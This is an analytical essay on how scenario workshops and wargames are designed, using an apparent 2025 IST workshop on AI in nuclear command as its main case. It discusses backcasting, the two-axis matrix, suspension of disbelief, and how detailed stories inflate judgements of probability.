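Facilitated groups worked through this material in one day. IST's account does not specify whether each group took one world or all four. Assuming six hours of working time, a group that answered the first 17 questions for every world, and then the last one once, would have about five minutes for each of its 69 answers. A group with one world would have 20 minutes per question. But if 60 people were divided evenly among the four worlds, each group would have 15 members, and each member could speak for 80 seconds per question. A facilitator has to stop a few confident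 people from using most of the 20 minutes.

### One world worked through

The second question on IST's list is an exercise in backcasting, which means starting from a described future and working out which decisions and events would have led to it. *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007), a survey of 23 scenario techniques, explains that people who reason forward from the present tend to carry its assumptions with them. It gives the example of John Anderson of NASA, who had engineers imagine a one-day trip to Jupiter, which would really take months at least. He then asked which technologies the trip must have required, and which ones those must have required in turn, until the engineers reached projects they could start now.

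Suppose that a group has the AI Stability Zone. In 2030 seven states have signed the declaration, so China and the United States must have agreed on a text some time before. Something must have frightened them into it, and IST's description supplies the near misses. For those to happen, somebody must first have given AI a role in which its mistakes could matter. Put in order of date, the group's answer might look like this invented one:

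1. 2025–2026: Several nuclear-armed states start using language models to summarise intelligence for the staffs who advise on alert levels.
2. 2026: During a crisis over Ukraine, a model reports a movement of warheads that never took place, and one side raises its alert level before an analyst finds the mistake.
3. 2027: A similar error over Taiwan brings American and Chinese forces close to firing.
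4. 2027: The governments establish that AI caused both incidents, and tell each other.
5. 2027: China and the United States agree on a declaration that bars AI from changing target lists on its own.
6. 2028: Britain, France, India, Pakistan and Russia sign it, and Kim Jong Un makes his speech.
7. 2028: Engineers find a way to prove compliance without exposing secret systems.
8. January 2029: The next American president keeps the declaration.
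9. 2029–2030: Armed forces install AI tools that meet the rules, and retrain their crews.

The fourth event is easy to miss when reading forward, because IST's description goes straight from the near misses to the cooperation. A government that raised its alert because of a faulty summary would have good reasons to keep quiet, and its rival might never learn what had happened. The group could conclude that states need a confidential way to report AI errors to each other, which would be useful in the other worlds too. It might also ask whether any route to this world avoids the near misses. IST did not ask participants how likely the whole chain is, which is a separate question.

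The seventh event has a technical difficulty that is easy to miss. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a declared program followed the rules, but not that a state had no undeclared program.

The group then turns to the three functions. In decision support, only a human can order a launch, but software has helped prepare the options that person sees. If a president has ten minutes to decide and the staff need fifteen to check where an option came from, the president has to choose before the check is finished. In adaptive targeting, AI may not recommend targets in this world, but it may be used for monitoring and planning. When a monitoring tool reports that a mobile launcher has moved, a human planner will change the target list. Whether this breaks the ban depends on whether the report counts as monitoring or as a recommendation.

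Strategic warning has fewer false alarms in this world, but combining the data brings a new risk that satellites and radar will be wrong at the same time. Suppose each raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If their errors are independent, both raise one on the same day only once in a million days. Now suppose one program interprets both streams, and a tenth of the false satellite alarms carry over to the radar. Both then raise a false alarm on one day in ten thousand, a hundred times as often, while the officers on duty still believe they have two independent confirmations.

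In the net assessment, the group might be most concerned that the human in the loop has no time to check anything and most excited that earlier detection could give a leader several more minutes. Its research question could be how long a staff officer needs to trace an AI-written option back to its sources. Researchers could measure this with ordinary officers and invented data.

### Where the two axes come from

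Pierre Wack drew a matrix of this kind in the late 1960s, when he was working for Shell's French company. One axis was the availability of natural gas, and the other was whether France would liberalise its oil regime. The method spread through Global Business Network (GBN), a consulting firm that Peter Schwartz, a former head of scenario planning at Shell, co-founded in 1987. Schwartz's best-seller *The Art of the Long View* (1991) made the matrix the default technique. Bishop and his co-authors credit Wack with creating it, while Schultz, Crews and Lum (2012), in the *Journal of Futures Studies*, credit Schwartz's co-founder Jay Ogilvy. Perhaps Wack had the idea and GBN turned it into a procedure others could follow.

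In that procedure, planners list the forces that could shape the future, pick the two that seem most important and most uncertain, cross them to form a grid of four cells, and give each cell a title and a story. Scearce and Fulton (2004), in *What If?*, GBN's guide for non-profit organisations, explain that scenarios come in sets of three or four because they are hypotheses rather than predictions. An organisation then tries "living" in each world to see what it would do there. IST's exercise has the same elements, including the four titled worlds.

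Doug Randall may link IST's workshop to GBN. *An Abrupt Climate Change Scenario and Its Implications* (Schwartz and Randall, 2003) described a sudden change of climate for American defence planners. *Global Climate Change* (Cleyet, 2004), a post to a physics mailing list, passed on a description of that Doug Randall as co-head of GBN's consulting practice. He is probably the same person as IST's adviser, who shares his name and speciality, but IST's pages on the workshop don't mention GBN.

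IST followed the standard procedure except that it gave participants finished worlds instead of having them build their own. Bishop and colleagues call this technique incasting and consider it the easiest kind of scenario work for participants, who don't have to struggle with the uncertainties themselves. But people may find ready-made worlds irrelevant and care less about them.

### A workshop whose participants built the worlds

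J. Peter Scoblic, a fellow at the think tank New America, used the same matrix for a different purpose in *The Uncertainty of the Unthinkable* (2023). He wanted to loosen American nuclear experts' assumptions about the dangers the United States could face in 2043, because he thought the experts were recycling Cold War arguments with more confidence than the evidence allowed.

Scoblic sent a survey to 100 professionals and received 50 replies. Of the respondents, 78 per cent listed Russia among their top three concerns, but only 24 per cent expected it to be a top danger in 2043. Half named American political dysfunction as an influence on future nuclear dangers, the most common answer. Twenty of the respondents then met online for a day. They suggested driving forces, first alone and then in teams, and Scoblic chose two: political polarisation in the United States and international cooperation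 against climate change. These formed a grid with four cells. Four teams of five each took one cell, described an internally consistent world, and explained how it had come about.

| | IST (April 2025) | Scoblic (November 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | More than 60, in Washington | 20, online |
| Who chose the axes | The organisers | Scoblic, after a survey and discussion |
| Who made the worlds | The organisers, beforehand | The teams, with Scoblic writing them up afterwards |
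| End date | 2030 | 2043 |
| Final task | Name the biggest open questions | Present a world and the path to it |

Neither of Scoblic's axes concerns nuclear weapons, so the teams had to work out the nuclear consequences. In the world with more polarisation and more conflict over climate, Gulf states short of water buy Chinese reactors to power desalination. In 2036, American intelligence agencies warn that Iran has built a bomb, and a drought in Gaza helps push the region towards nuclear war. But worlds built this way reveal little about a specific matter such as missile-warning software.

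Writing the paths was also informative. Participants struggled to think of a plausible way for American politics to become less divided, a difficulty they would not have faced if they had been given a finished description. In a survey afterwards, they gave the exercise a median rating of 4 out of 5 for usefulness. Few said that it had changed their opinions about future nuclear dangers, though one who reported little change added, "We considered ideas I had never brought to mind."

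### Objections to two axes

Bishop and colleagues think it almost impossible to capture the uncertainties of the future with only two dimensions. An older technique, morphological analysis, allows any number of uncertainties, each with several possible outcomes, and a scenario combines one outcome from each. Five uncertainties with three outcomes each give 243 combinations, so planners use software to remove the impossible ones. IST could have added two axes, for how evenly countries adopt AI and how reliable it is, but the resulting 16 worlds would have been far too many for a day.

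Scoblic replies that scenarios are not supposed to be exhaustive or predictive, and that four stories can still reduce the number of possibilities nobody has considered. That is a good answer when the aim is to stretch people's imagination, but a weaker one when organisers want policy advice. Working in all four of IST's worlds is not enough to show that a safeguard is robust, because the group has tested it against only four combinations, none of which has highly reliable AI.

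According to Schultz, Crews and Lum, critics also complain that the axes produce a "flatland" in which participants never question the ideologies they brought with them. All four of IST's worlds, for example, still have nuclear deterrence, and none includes a government giving up its nuclear weapons or a new one acquiring them. Schultz, Crews and Lum tried a different process at a large American company. Participants built timelines and mapped the consequences of each trend and how the trends influenced one another before writing stories with characters. They say the resulting scenarios are now embedded in the company's culture, which is encouraging, though they are assessing their own method.

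An axis can also be flawed because one end is clearly better than the other. The UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, teaches the method with an example that crosses fast or slow adoption of technology with high or low social cohesion. One corner is "a thriving, inclusive digital society", while the opposite corner is divided and has little innovation. The choice between them is obvious without a workshop. IST's axis of strong and weak norms has the same fault. Planners can avoid it by making the ends different in kind, so that experts could reasonably disagree about which is safer. One end might be a strict treaty between China and the United States alone, and the other a loose declaration signed by all nine nuclear-armed states.

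The axes also don't reliably bring people together, although advocates often recommend them for that purpose. For *Practicing the scenario axes technique* (2006), van 't Klooster and van Asselt spent two years observing professional futurists at a Dutch planning institute. They found the axes being used side by side as a backbone, a building scaffold and a foundation. As the names suggest, a backbone stays in the finished scenarios, whereas a scaffold is removed once they are built. IST may have used its two uncertainties as a scaffold, since it printed them but drew no grid.

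Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method*, likewise contrast two readings of the matrix. The first is a grid, in which each axis has two settings and every cell needs its own distinct world. The second is a set of frames, in which each axis runs from less to more and a cell shows only roughly where a story belongs. Asymmetric Instability is a mistake on the first reading but acceptable on the second, because it has less AI overall than the AI Arms Race and weaker shared rules than Human-Controlled Stability. Organisers who choose the second reading give up the clean comparisons that make a grid attractive.

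### Real or fictional states, and one world or several

IST used the names of real countries in 2025, whereas Wehsener and colleagues used invented ones in their earlier tabletop exercise. Real names require less explanation, because participants already know that Taiwan is an island and that Pakistan's main rival is India. But they also invite political disputes. IST cast China and the United States as the careful powers and Russia, Pakistan and North Korea as the reckless ones, and a Pakistani general would probably take up workshop time disputing that. Real names also make it harder for people with clearances to avoid commenting on real systems. Fictional countries reduce these problems, but the writers have to supply geography, alliances and history.

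A workshop that uses a single scenario has time to develop it in detail, but a reader with nothing to compare it with can easily mistake it for a forecast. In 2003, Schwartz and Randall wrote a single climate scenario, and the climate scientists they consulted warned that it was extreme because the changes would probably strike a few regions rather than the whole globe. Using several scenarios reduces the risk of such a misreading but leaves less time for each.

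An experimental wargame keeps the scenario the same and changes one factor. For *Algorithmic Stability*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran crisis games in early 2023 as a randomised controlled trial. The players had at least ten years of experience in national security, and the games varied how much they knew about a rival's use of AI. This design avoids the confusion that arises when comparing Human-Controlled Stability with Asymmetric Instability, which differ in several ways at once.

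Software can produce varied scenarios with less effort than a workshop. The Heritage Foundation (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 run a nuclear scenario 100 times, more often than any workshop could meet. The runs were split into ten batches of ten, with random changes to assumptions such as the cohesion of alliances and leaders' willingness to take risks. But the runs show how one language model continues a story under different assumptions, and they contain no new judgement from an officer or a diplomat.

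### Fixed or branching events, and near or distant dates

Participants explain and analyse IST's fixed worlds, but their decisions don't change what happens next. In a branching design, the future splits at each important event. The Mont Fleur scenarios, which South African leaders wrote in 1991 as apartheid was ending, can be read this way. Scearce and Fulton describe the four outcomes. In Ostrich, negotiations between the government and the African National Congress (ANC) break down. In Lame Duck, they succeed, but the transition drags on and produces a government too weak to satisfy anyone. In Icarus, the ANC takes power and spends too much, and the economy crashes. In Flight of the Flamingos, the parties and their supporters rise slowly together. Each fork is a decision that somebody in the country could influence, which is harder to see in a grid.

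A branching scenario grows quickly, however. Three forks with two outcomes each lead to eight endings, and organisers have to write material for all of them or improvise. Bishop and colleagues add that real events seldom follow one another in a fixed sequence. Future mapping is a compromise in which participants receive the endings and a stock of possible events, then arrange the events into a path. This saves time, but an event that the organisers didn't think of, such as governments admitting their AI errors to each other, is likely to be left out.

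A scenario's date affects how much of the present people carry into it. HCSS (2025), a Dutch think tank, set its fictional "2030 Flash War" in the Taiwan Strait only five years ahead, and IST set its worlds equally near. That is close enough for officials to connect the story to systems they are already buying. But five years is short for nuclear command, where equipment can stay in service for decades, and AI may change faster than the writers expect.

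Events also overtake scenarios set in the near future. By December 2026, a third of IST's five years has passed. China and the United States have reportedly agreed that humans should be involved in major military decisions, apparently without the near misses that led to cooperation in the AI Stability Zone. Events overtake scenarios set further ahead too, because those stories start in the present. Scoblic's story about water and reactors correctly had Donald Trump winning the 2024 election, but also had Russia capturing Kyiv in mid-2025. War began in Gaza before the report came out in November 2023, so Scoblic added a note that the scenario imagined a different conflict.

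## What does it mean to ask participants to suspend disbelief?

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) wrote four worlds for its April 2025 workshop, and an expert could find something to dispute in each. The organisers evidently expected this. In their instructions they admit that the descriptions have limits "due to time and classification constraints", urge participants not to "fight the scenario", and ask them to suspend disbelief "within reason". To suspend disbelief is to treat an invented premise as true for a while and reason within it, instead of fighting the scenario by disputing that premise. IST left participants to judge how much was within reason.

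### What participants need to accept

The AI Stability Zone shows how much a request to suspend disbelief could cover. Its premise is that by 2030 AI is deeply integrated into nuclear command and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have signed a declaration restricting it. The narrative also includes causal claims: near misses drove leaders to cooperate, machine learning reduced false alarms, and a cryptographic technique ensures compliance. A participant might even think the organisers want them to agree that such a world is likely.

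Participants need to accept a scenario's premise only for the sake of the exercise. Office workers in a fire drill walk down the stairs without believing that the building is on fire or ever will be, and they still find out whether the doors open. Participants can likewise disagree about how likely a scenario is and still assess what would happen in it. Suppose an optimist gives the AI Stability Zone a 40 per cent chance of coming about and a sceptic gives it 2 per cent, but both think that its declaration would fail 30 per cent of the time in that world. Multiplying these chances puts the overall risk that the zone comes about and its declaration then fails at 12 per cent for the optimist and 0.6 per cent for the sceptic, but a workshop about the declaration needs only the 30 per cent.

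The sceptic's reasons can still matter. If he thinks China would sign only after hiding a second system, every future in which he can imagine the declaration includes cheating, so his estimate of failure should be higher. When someone says "that would never happen", a facilitator can usefully ask what would have to come first. Participants can answer under IST's second question, which covers the decisions and events that lead to each world.

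Asking participants to accept a scenario's causal claims as well as its premises would defeat the purpose of the exercise. To prove that the square root of two is not a fraction, a mathematician supposes that it is, then checks each later step as strictly as ever until she reaches a contradiction. A group can likewise suppose that governments have promised to keep a human in the loop, then ask whether a human with six minutes to decide could overrule the software. If the group also had to accept that the promise works, it would have little left to discuss.

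The same statement can be a premise in one exercise and a disputed claim in another. "AI has cut false alarms to one a year" is a fair premise for a discussion of how presidents would use a better warning system. In a discussion of whether AI makes warning more reliable, it assumes the answer. Organisers should ask participants to accept the assumptions a discussion needs, but leave the question under discussion open.

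### Coleridge's phrase and synthetic experience

The phrase comes from Samuel Taylor Coleridge, who in 1817 described "that willing suspension of disbelief for the moment, which constitutes poetic faith". Perla and McGrady (2011) point out in *Why Wargaming Works* that Coleridge was writing about the author's task of making the story believable enough. The reader only has to enter it honestly. People who run exercises sometimes use the phrase to mean that players should give the designer the benefit of the doubt, which shifts that work from the designer to the players.

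IST's instruction is closer to this second use. This is partly excusable because each world is only four or five paragraphs long and the details that would convince an officer might be secret. But if several experts find the same sentence unbelievable, Coleridge's version suggests that the organisers should try rewriting it before they blame the experts.

Perla and McGrady, analysts at CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, think a good game affects people by providing synthetic experience, an invented experience that leaders can draw on later much as they would on a real one. Novels and films present a story, whereas the players of a game construct part of it through their decisions and have to live with the results. Players suspend disbelief when they take on their roles, and again when they act in them.

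A story alone may be enough to influence a president. By one account, *The Cobra Event*, Richard Preston's novel about a biological attack, made more of an impression on Bill Clinton than anything he had learned about the subject from official sources. The White House also ran a wargame on biological terrorism in March 1998. Clinton called a special cabinet meeting the next month and then asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. It is unclear how much the novel contributed to these decisions.

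By this theory, a scenario workshop offers much less than a game. Perla and McGrady write that strictly intellectual exercises, including simple scenario-based planning, seldom create emotional or psychological stress. IST's handout gives participants no roles to play and no decisions whose consequences they must face, so they probably learned little about how they would behave if missiles were on the way. That would be a serious fault in a commander's training, but it matters less in a workshop meant to produce safeguards and research questions.

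The psychological evidence for the theory is thin, as Perla and McGrady admit. In the model they adopt, readers at first believe everything they read and then sort fact from fiction in a slower process. They may do little of this sorting if they don't have to act on the information. Perla and McGrady cite an experiment in which students read about how George Washington became the first American president. Some read a factual passage and others a version that cast doubt on the outcome. The second group took longer to confirm that Washington had been the first president, although they already knew it. Perla and McGrady find the experiment a bit odd and say that it "doesn't prove much". Their argument also has a gap, because if the need to act prompts the checking, players should check a story more carefully than readers do, yet the theory expects players to disbelieve it less.

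Perla and McGrady are more convincing about the danger. In June 2001 former senator Sam Nunn played the president in Dark Winter, a game about a smallpox attack, and other experienced officials filled senior roles. The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, which Perla and McGrady consider far too many. At that rate one case leads to 1,000 new ones in the third round of infection, compared with 27 if each person infects three. Some of the game's assumptions were reused in exercises about other diseases. Nunn later told Congress that the simulated National Security Council had been "desperate". The players had to accept that an attack had taken place, but they also absorbed a claim about how smallpox spreads, and that claim shaped the lesson Nunn took to Congress.

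### Immersion and realism

Drawing on experience as CNA's lead wargame designer, Sepinsky (2021) argues in *Is It a Wargame?* against adding detail to make people believe in a world, as organisers often do. Some of the most rigorous games Sepinsky took part in had little lasting effect on their sponsors, while many hastily assembled ones made sponsors think hard about their plans. David Banks of King's College London takes a similar view in Lux Capital's *Why immersion — and not realism — is critical for wargaming*. Banks says that a Second World War game with a 65-page rulebook has much more in common with a game that has an eight-page rulebook than with the war.

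Banks prefers to ask whether a game does what its designers built it to do, and thinks it needs engaged players for that. Wargamers commonly argue that people absorbed in a role will decide much as the real decision-maker would. Few have tested such beliefs. In *An experimental intervention to investigate user perceptions*, Smith, Ringrose and Barker (2024) examined the common view that computer wargames engage groups less well than manual ones. They found little empirical evidence for it and ran their own experiment.

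Players can make discoveries in a scenario without believing it likely, as one of Banks's examples shows. In a game that King's built for NATO, South Korea had developed nuclear weapons in response to North Korean threats. The American team, which included people who had studied US foreign policy for 20 years, then recognised Taiwan, although China had not invaded it. The team wanted to show Japan and other allies that they could still rely on the United States and did not need their own nuclear weapons. Banks suspects that most of the players would have ruled out recognition beforehand. It remains unlikely, but the players found a route to it that nobody in the room had considered.

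There is also a case for realism. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of military decisions by language models, quotes the view that players develop empathy when they "feel the weight of decision-making", which requires realism. This conflicts with Banks less than it seems to, because a game can portray the people in a crisis realistically without describing their equipment in detail. Banks mentions research by John Emery on RAND's nuclear wargames of the 1950s and 1960s, in which the more mathematical designs tended to produce more nuclear escalation than those that left room for negotiation. It is unknown which kind came closer to what real leaders would have done.

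Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023), in *Wargames as Data*, describe a three-way trade-off between realism, engagement and usefulness for analysis. More realistic detail makes it harder to tell which factor caused a decision, but players who find a stripped-down game dull may choose carelessly. Removing detail also doesn't stop players from drawing on what they know of the real world. In SIGNAL, a game about nuclear escalation that the team worked on, players treated a large country at the top of an unlabelled map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe. Each workshop participant probably fills the gaps in a short description with their own assumptions in the same way.

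Immersion may also make people less critical. *Immersion in Persuasive Gaming* (2016), a master's thesis from Erasmus University Rotterdam, cites earlier research finding that immersion in interactive media made people more open to its messages. If officials react similarly, a gripping scenario may lead them to accept its causal claims along with its premise. This would be separate from any effect that imagining an event has on how probable it seems. A clear description may therefore work better than an exciting one in a workshop meant to examine those claims.

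### Why organisers discourage objections, and when they shouldn't

The obvious reason to ask participants to suspend disbelief is to save time. If a group of 15 spends 40 minutes on whether Kim Jong Un would give the speech in the AI Stability Zone, that takes ten person-hours of expert time. At 20 minutes a question, it also leaves the group no time for two of IST's 18 questions.

Participants can also dispute a premise to escape an unpleasant question. Suppose a facilitator asks an official what he would advise if software reported a launch and radar showed nothing. The official replies that the two systems would never disagree for long. He may be right, but the objection spares him from admitting that he doesn't know who would decide.

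*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) catalogues the ways professional wargames fail. It describes "spoil-sport" players, who refuse to acknowledge the game and may wreck it for everyone else. Such players destroy what the paper calls the magic circle, the special time and place in which a game's rules hold. Weuve and colleagues regard entering this circle as essentially the same as suspending disbelief.

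Yet many of the failures in Weuve and colleagues' catalogue begin with the organisers. Players may distrust the data, not understand how a model produced its results, or feel that their choices make no difference. When players push back because a game doesn't fit their preconceptions, Weuve and colleagues suspect the staff may have explained it badly. They based the list largely on their own experience and don't claim their approach is strictly scientific, so the list is more useful for identifying possible failures than for estimating how common they are.

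A story in their appendix shows how a participant's objection can expose an error. Robert Rubel of the US Naval War College recalls a student game in which the air commanders kept complaining about the results of their attacks, which the staff had calculated with a RAND computer model. After extensive digging, the staff found that the model gave the commanders' aircraft only 25 per cent effectiveness at night, a figure that dated from before night-vision goggles. Nobody had corrected it when updating other parts of the model, and Rubel hates to think what decisions people might have based on it. If the staff had told the students to stop fighting the scenario, the error would have stayed in the model.

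Participants' doubts can also become findings directly. For *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), RAND ran the same two-hour exercise four times with different participants, who played the president's security advisers after a massive cyberattack. In every run, participants questioned whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of the vehicles, robots and infrastructure under attack. RAND made this one of its key issues and concluded that the government would need to know which systems were in use and how to work with the companies that ran them, and that the systems might need shutdown switches and manual backups.

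A facilitator can sort objections by asking whether each one, if right, would change the group's answer. Doubts about Kim's speech would change little in a discussion of American decision support, but the problem the air commanders complained about affected the result of every night attack.

### An engineer objects to the zero-knowledge proofs

In the AI Stability Zone, cryptographic zero-knowledge proofs help ensure "traceability and compliance" with the rules on AI. Suppose an AI engineer in the group says these proofs could not do what the narrative needs.

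She might reason as follows. A government could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a program, keep the program itself secret, and later prove that the program with that fingerprint had produced a particular output from a particular input. This would be valuable because a rival could check the claim without seeing the program. But the proof would not rule out undeclared programs, nor would it show that the input was genuine satellite data or that a human had exercised judgement. A digital signature can show that somebody used an officer's key to approve a recommendation, but not that the officer thought about it first. Human oversight at every stage is the central promise in this world, and it is the promise the proofs are least able to check.

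To save time, the facilitator tells the group to assume that zero-knowledge proofs work. When the group reaches IST's question about guardrails, someone suggests using these proofs, and nobody objects because of that instruction. Someone reading the notes would think that a room of experts, including an AI engineer, had endorsed the technique.

Some invented figures show how far this could mislead a reader. Suppose the group thinks the declaration would survive a crisis 80 per cent of the time if the proofs worked and 30 per cent if they didn't. If the engineer gives the proofs a 10 per cent chance of working, her overall figure is 0.1 × 80 plus 0.9 × 30, or 35 per cent. The group would record 80 per cent in its notes, which is correct if the proofs work, but a hurried reader may not notice the condition.

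The group also loses the discussion that should have followed, about whether governments would admit inspectors to a command centre or let rivals watch their exercises if cryptography can't show that a human was in charge. The diplomats might have had a lot to say about that, but only after the engineer had explained the problem. In IST's 2023 exercise, AI researchers doubted that the invented systems were realistic, while policy experts could not tell whether they were, so a group without an engineer might have missed the problem.

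Rubel would call the facilitator's ruling a hand wave, which in a wargame means that the umpires let something happen although nobody has shown that it is possible. Rubel accepts hand waves in games about future capabilities, provided that somebody keeps close track of the assumptions. A workshop can do this with a log of disputed premises. It takes a minute or two to write an entry, after which the group carries on. An invented log for the AI Stability Zone might contain these entries:

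| Statement in the scenario | Objection | What the group assumed in order to continue | Conclusions that depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs ensure compliance | They cannot reveal an undeclared program or show that a human exercised judgement | The signatories have some means of checking that they trust | Any advice to rely on the declaration in a crisis |
| Machine learning reduces false alarms | Developers have no data on real attacks with which to test it | It does so in peacetime; nobody knows about a crisis | Estimates of how much time a leader gains |
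| Kim Jong Un gives assurances in a speech | He would gain nothing by it | He gives the speech | None about American decision support |

The third column matters most during the session. The engineer only has to reason about governments that trust some way of checking on each other, and doesn't have to agree that the proofs work. After the workshop, readers can use the last column to see which conclusions fail if an objection turns out to be right. If most of the important conclusions depend on one disputed statement, the organisers know to investigate it next.

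Thomas Nagle, a retired US Army strategist, recommends something close to this in War on the Rocks' *Conflicts in Wargames*. He wants controllers to document the disagreements that debate did not resolve and to build an objection phase into every game, so that people routinely challenge each other. Nagle argues mainly from research on how executives use advisers who disagree, which is suggestive but does not test the practice in wargames.

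Such a record matters even more in a scenario workshop. After a wargame, analysts can examine the players' moves as well as their remarks. After a workshop, they have only the remarks, so a facilitator who excludes an objection removes part of the evidence.

The log could also preserve classified information. The engineer's objection can be recorded because it rests on published mathematics, but a cleared officer who objects to a detail about missile warning could accidentally reveal a secret. Organisers can leave out names and tell participants beforehand to raise only objections that they could defend from public sources. The log will then omit some objections, so readers should not take a short list as a sign that the scenario was sound.

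### Keeping belief and premise apart

Before the workshop, organisers can list what they want participants to assume, separately from the story. Smith and colleagues at RAND did part of this by telling participants that technology and world politics would be much as they were at the time, except where the scenario specified a change. A list for the AI Stability Zone might include the signatures, the ban on letting AI recommend targets, and the date, but it would omit the claim that the rules work.

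If participants receive the description of the world a week early, specialists can also object while there is still time to change it. The writers could fix the engineer's complaint in one sentence by replacing the proofs with "checks that the signatories trust". That would keep the premise and drop the doubtful technology. Coleridge expected authors to do this kind of work.

On the day, organisers can set aside time for disputes so that they don't come up at random. Policy Horizons Canada's *Module 6*, part of the Canadian government's foresight training, includes an activity for testing assumptions and suggests posting the rules of engagement on the wall. Ten minutes at the start and 20 at the end would probably be enough for a group working with one world. When players become so absorbed that they start trying to win, Banks recommends stopping now and then to remind everyone why they are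 there.

Working through several incompatible worlds also helps. Nobody can believe that all four of IST's worlds will exist in 2030, so participants who move between them have to treat each as a supposition. But comparing the worlds draws attention only to assumptions that differ between them. AI makes dangerous mistakes in all four, so the comparison wouldn't prompt a group to question that assumption.

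A debrief should follow at once. Weuve and colleagues quote Stephen Downes-Martin of the Naval War College, who estimates that 90 per cent of a game's data is in the players' heads and disappears unless somebody collects it immediately. The facilitator can ask each person, preferably in writing, what would follow if this world existed, which statements in it they reject, and whether they think it could come about. Someone may answer the first question carefully and still answer "no" to the last. Readers of the published results also need to know which parts to take seriously. Banks says the reports on the NATO game tell them which results the designers would defend and which to discount, because some parts of the model were there mainly to keep the game moving.

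## Does a scenario distort judgements of how likely it is?

A workshop participant who spends a day reasoning within the AI Stability Zone scenario may come to think it more likely, even if nobody offered any evidence for it. Psychologists have studied this kind of shift since the 1970s and have found it often, though not in every test. Some of them think it can benefit people.

### Why detail persuades

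A scenario can't be more likely than any one of its parts. For example, one claim might be that China and the United States will sign a declaration on nuclear AI by 2030. A longer claim might be that an AI error will bring their forces close to firing over Taiwan, and that they will then sign a declaration by 2030. Every future that fits the longer claim also fits the shorter one, so each added detail either lowers the probability or leaves it unchanged. Yet the longer claim sounds more plausible because it includes a reason for signing. Judging it more likely than the shorter claim is called the conjunction fallacy.

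The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested professionals for this error in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Their subjects were 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of whom were professional analysts and many of whom used scenarios. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations at some time in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events, using geometric means so that a few large estimates didn't dominate. Students answered similarly about floods. They put the chance of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2 per cent, and the chance of a Californian earthquake causing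 such a flood at 3.1 per cent.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than how likely both are. Suppose a forecaster gives the invasion a 1 per cent chance and thinks that, if it happened, there would be a 30 per cent chance of relations breaking down. The chance of both is 0.3 per cent. But she thinks of the 30 per cent first and doesn't reduce it enough. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. Of 115 students, 58 per cent wrongly thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had one. Another group was given the age of a second, unrelated man, which didn't help to explain the heart attack, and only 29 per cent made the error.

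The Istanbul forecasters have a possible defence, because the two groups were different people and nobody gave two inconsistent answers. The first group may not have thought of Poland. If so, the scenario reminded the second group of a cause the first had overlooked, and 0.14 per cent was the poorer estimate. The two averages can't both be right, but the comparison doesn't show which is wrong. Neither event happened in 1983, but that hardly helps to settle it, since both figures were below half of one per cent. This defence is harder to make for the heart-attack question, because each student saw both statements together.

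Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Burdensome Details* advises forecasters to be alarmed by the word "and", and to cut their estimate by a factor of at least four. A fixed discount is crude, since some details barely lower the probability and others should lower it by a factor of a thousand. The essay's other suggestion, to think of different reasons why relations might break down, is more useful because it raises the estimate for the bare outcome instead of only lowering the one for the story. Asking for counts also helps. When Tversky and Kahneman had students estimate percentages in the heart-attack problem, 65 per cent broke the rule, but only 25 per cent did so when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description. A facilitator could ask participants to picture 1,000 futures that start from today, then ask in how many China and the United States sign a declaration, and in how many of those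 a near miss came first.

### What eight steps do to a probability

The backcasting task in IST's workshop produces the kind of story that persuades people, because a good group will make each of the 8 to 10 steps follow naturally from the last. If every step has an 80 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, multiplying those chances gives the whole path a probability of about 17 per cent for eight steps and 11 per cent for ten. Most people would probably guess higher, because no single step is unlikely.

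| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | Whole path, 8 steps | Whole path, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 66% | 60% |
| 90% | 43% | 35% |
| 80% | 17% | 11% |
| 70% | 6% | 3% |

The table shows how quickly small disagreements about each step add up. If one participant gives each step a 70 per cent chance and another gives each 90 per cent, they would probably think they broadly agree, but their estimates for all eight steps happening differ more than sevenfold.

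The chance of each event depends on the events before it. A Chinese-American declaration might have a 10 per cent chance as things stand and a 60 per cent chance after a frightening incident over Taiwan. If the path already includes the incident, 60 per cent is the figure to use. Someone who multiplies each event's chance today will usually get a figure that is much too low, and may dismiss a world that deserves attention.

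A world can also be more likely than any single path to it. The invented path to the AI Stability Zone had nine events. If each has an 80 per cent chance, the whole path has a 13 per cent chance. But governments might also adopt strict rules after a near miss in Kashmir, or after a successful summit without any near miss. Suppose those routes have chances of 6 and 4 per cent. If no two of the three routes can happen together, their combined chance is 23 per cent, and there may be other routes that nobody has thought of. If routes can overlap, adding their chances counts some futures twice.

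The number of ways a scenario could come about depends on how narrowly it is defined. A great many paths lead to the AI Stability Zone if it only means deep integration of AI under strong rules. Very few lead to everything in IST's description, including the cryptographic proofs and Kim Jong Un's speech, and the chance of all of it coming true is close to zero. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) describes this as a balancing act, because analysts need enough detail to make a scenario relevant, but each detail they add makes it less likely. An organiser who wants a probability should ask about the broad condition and keep the detailed story for discussion.

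### What happens to people who imagine an outcome

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. Before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In the second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would play in a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of its season record did not differ. Some students in both experiments also had to explain the outcome they imagined, but this had no additional effect. Carroll concluded that an event seems more likely once it has become easier to picture.

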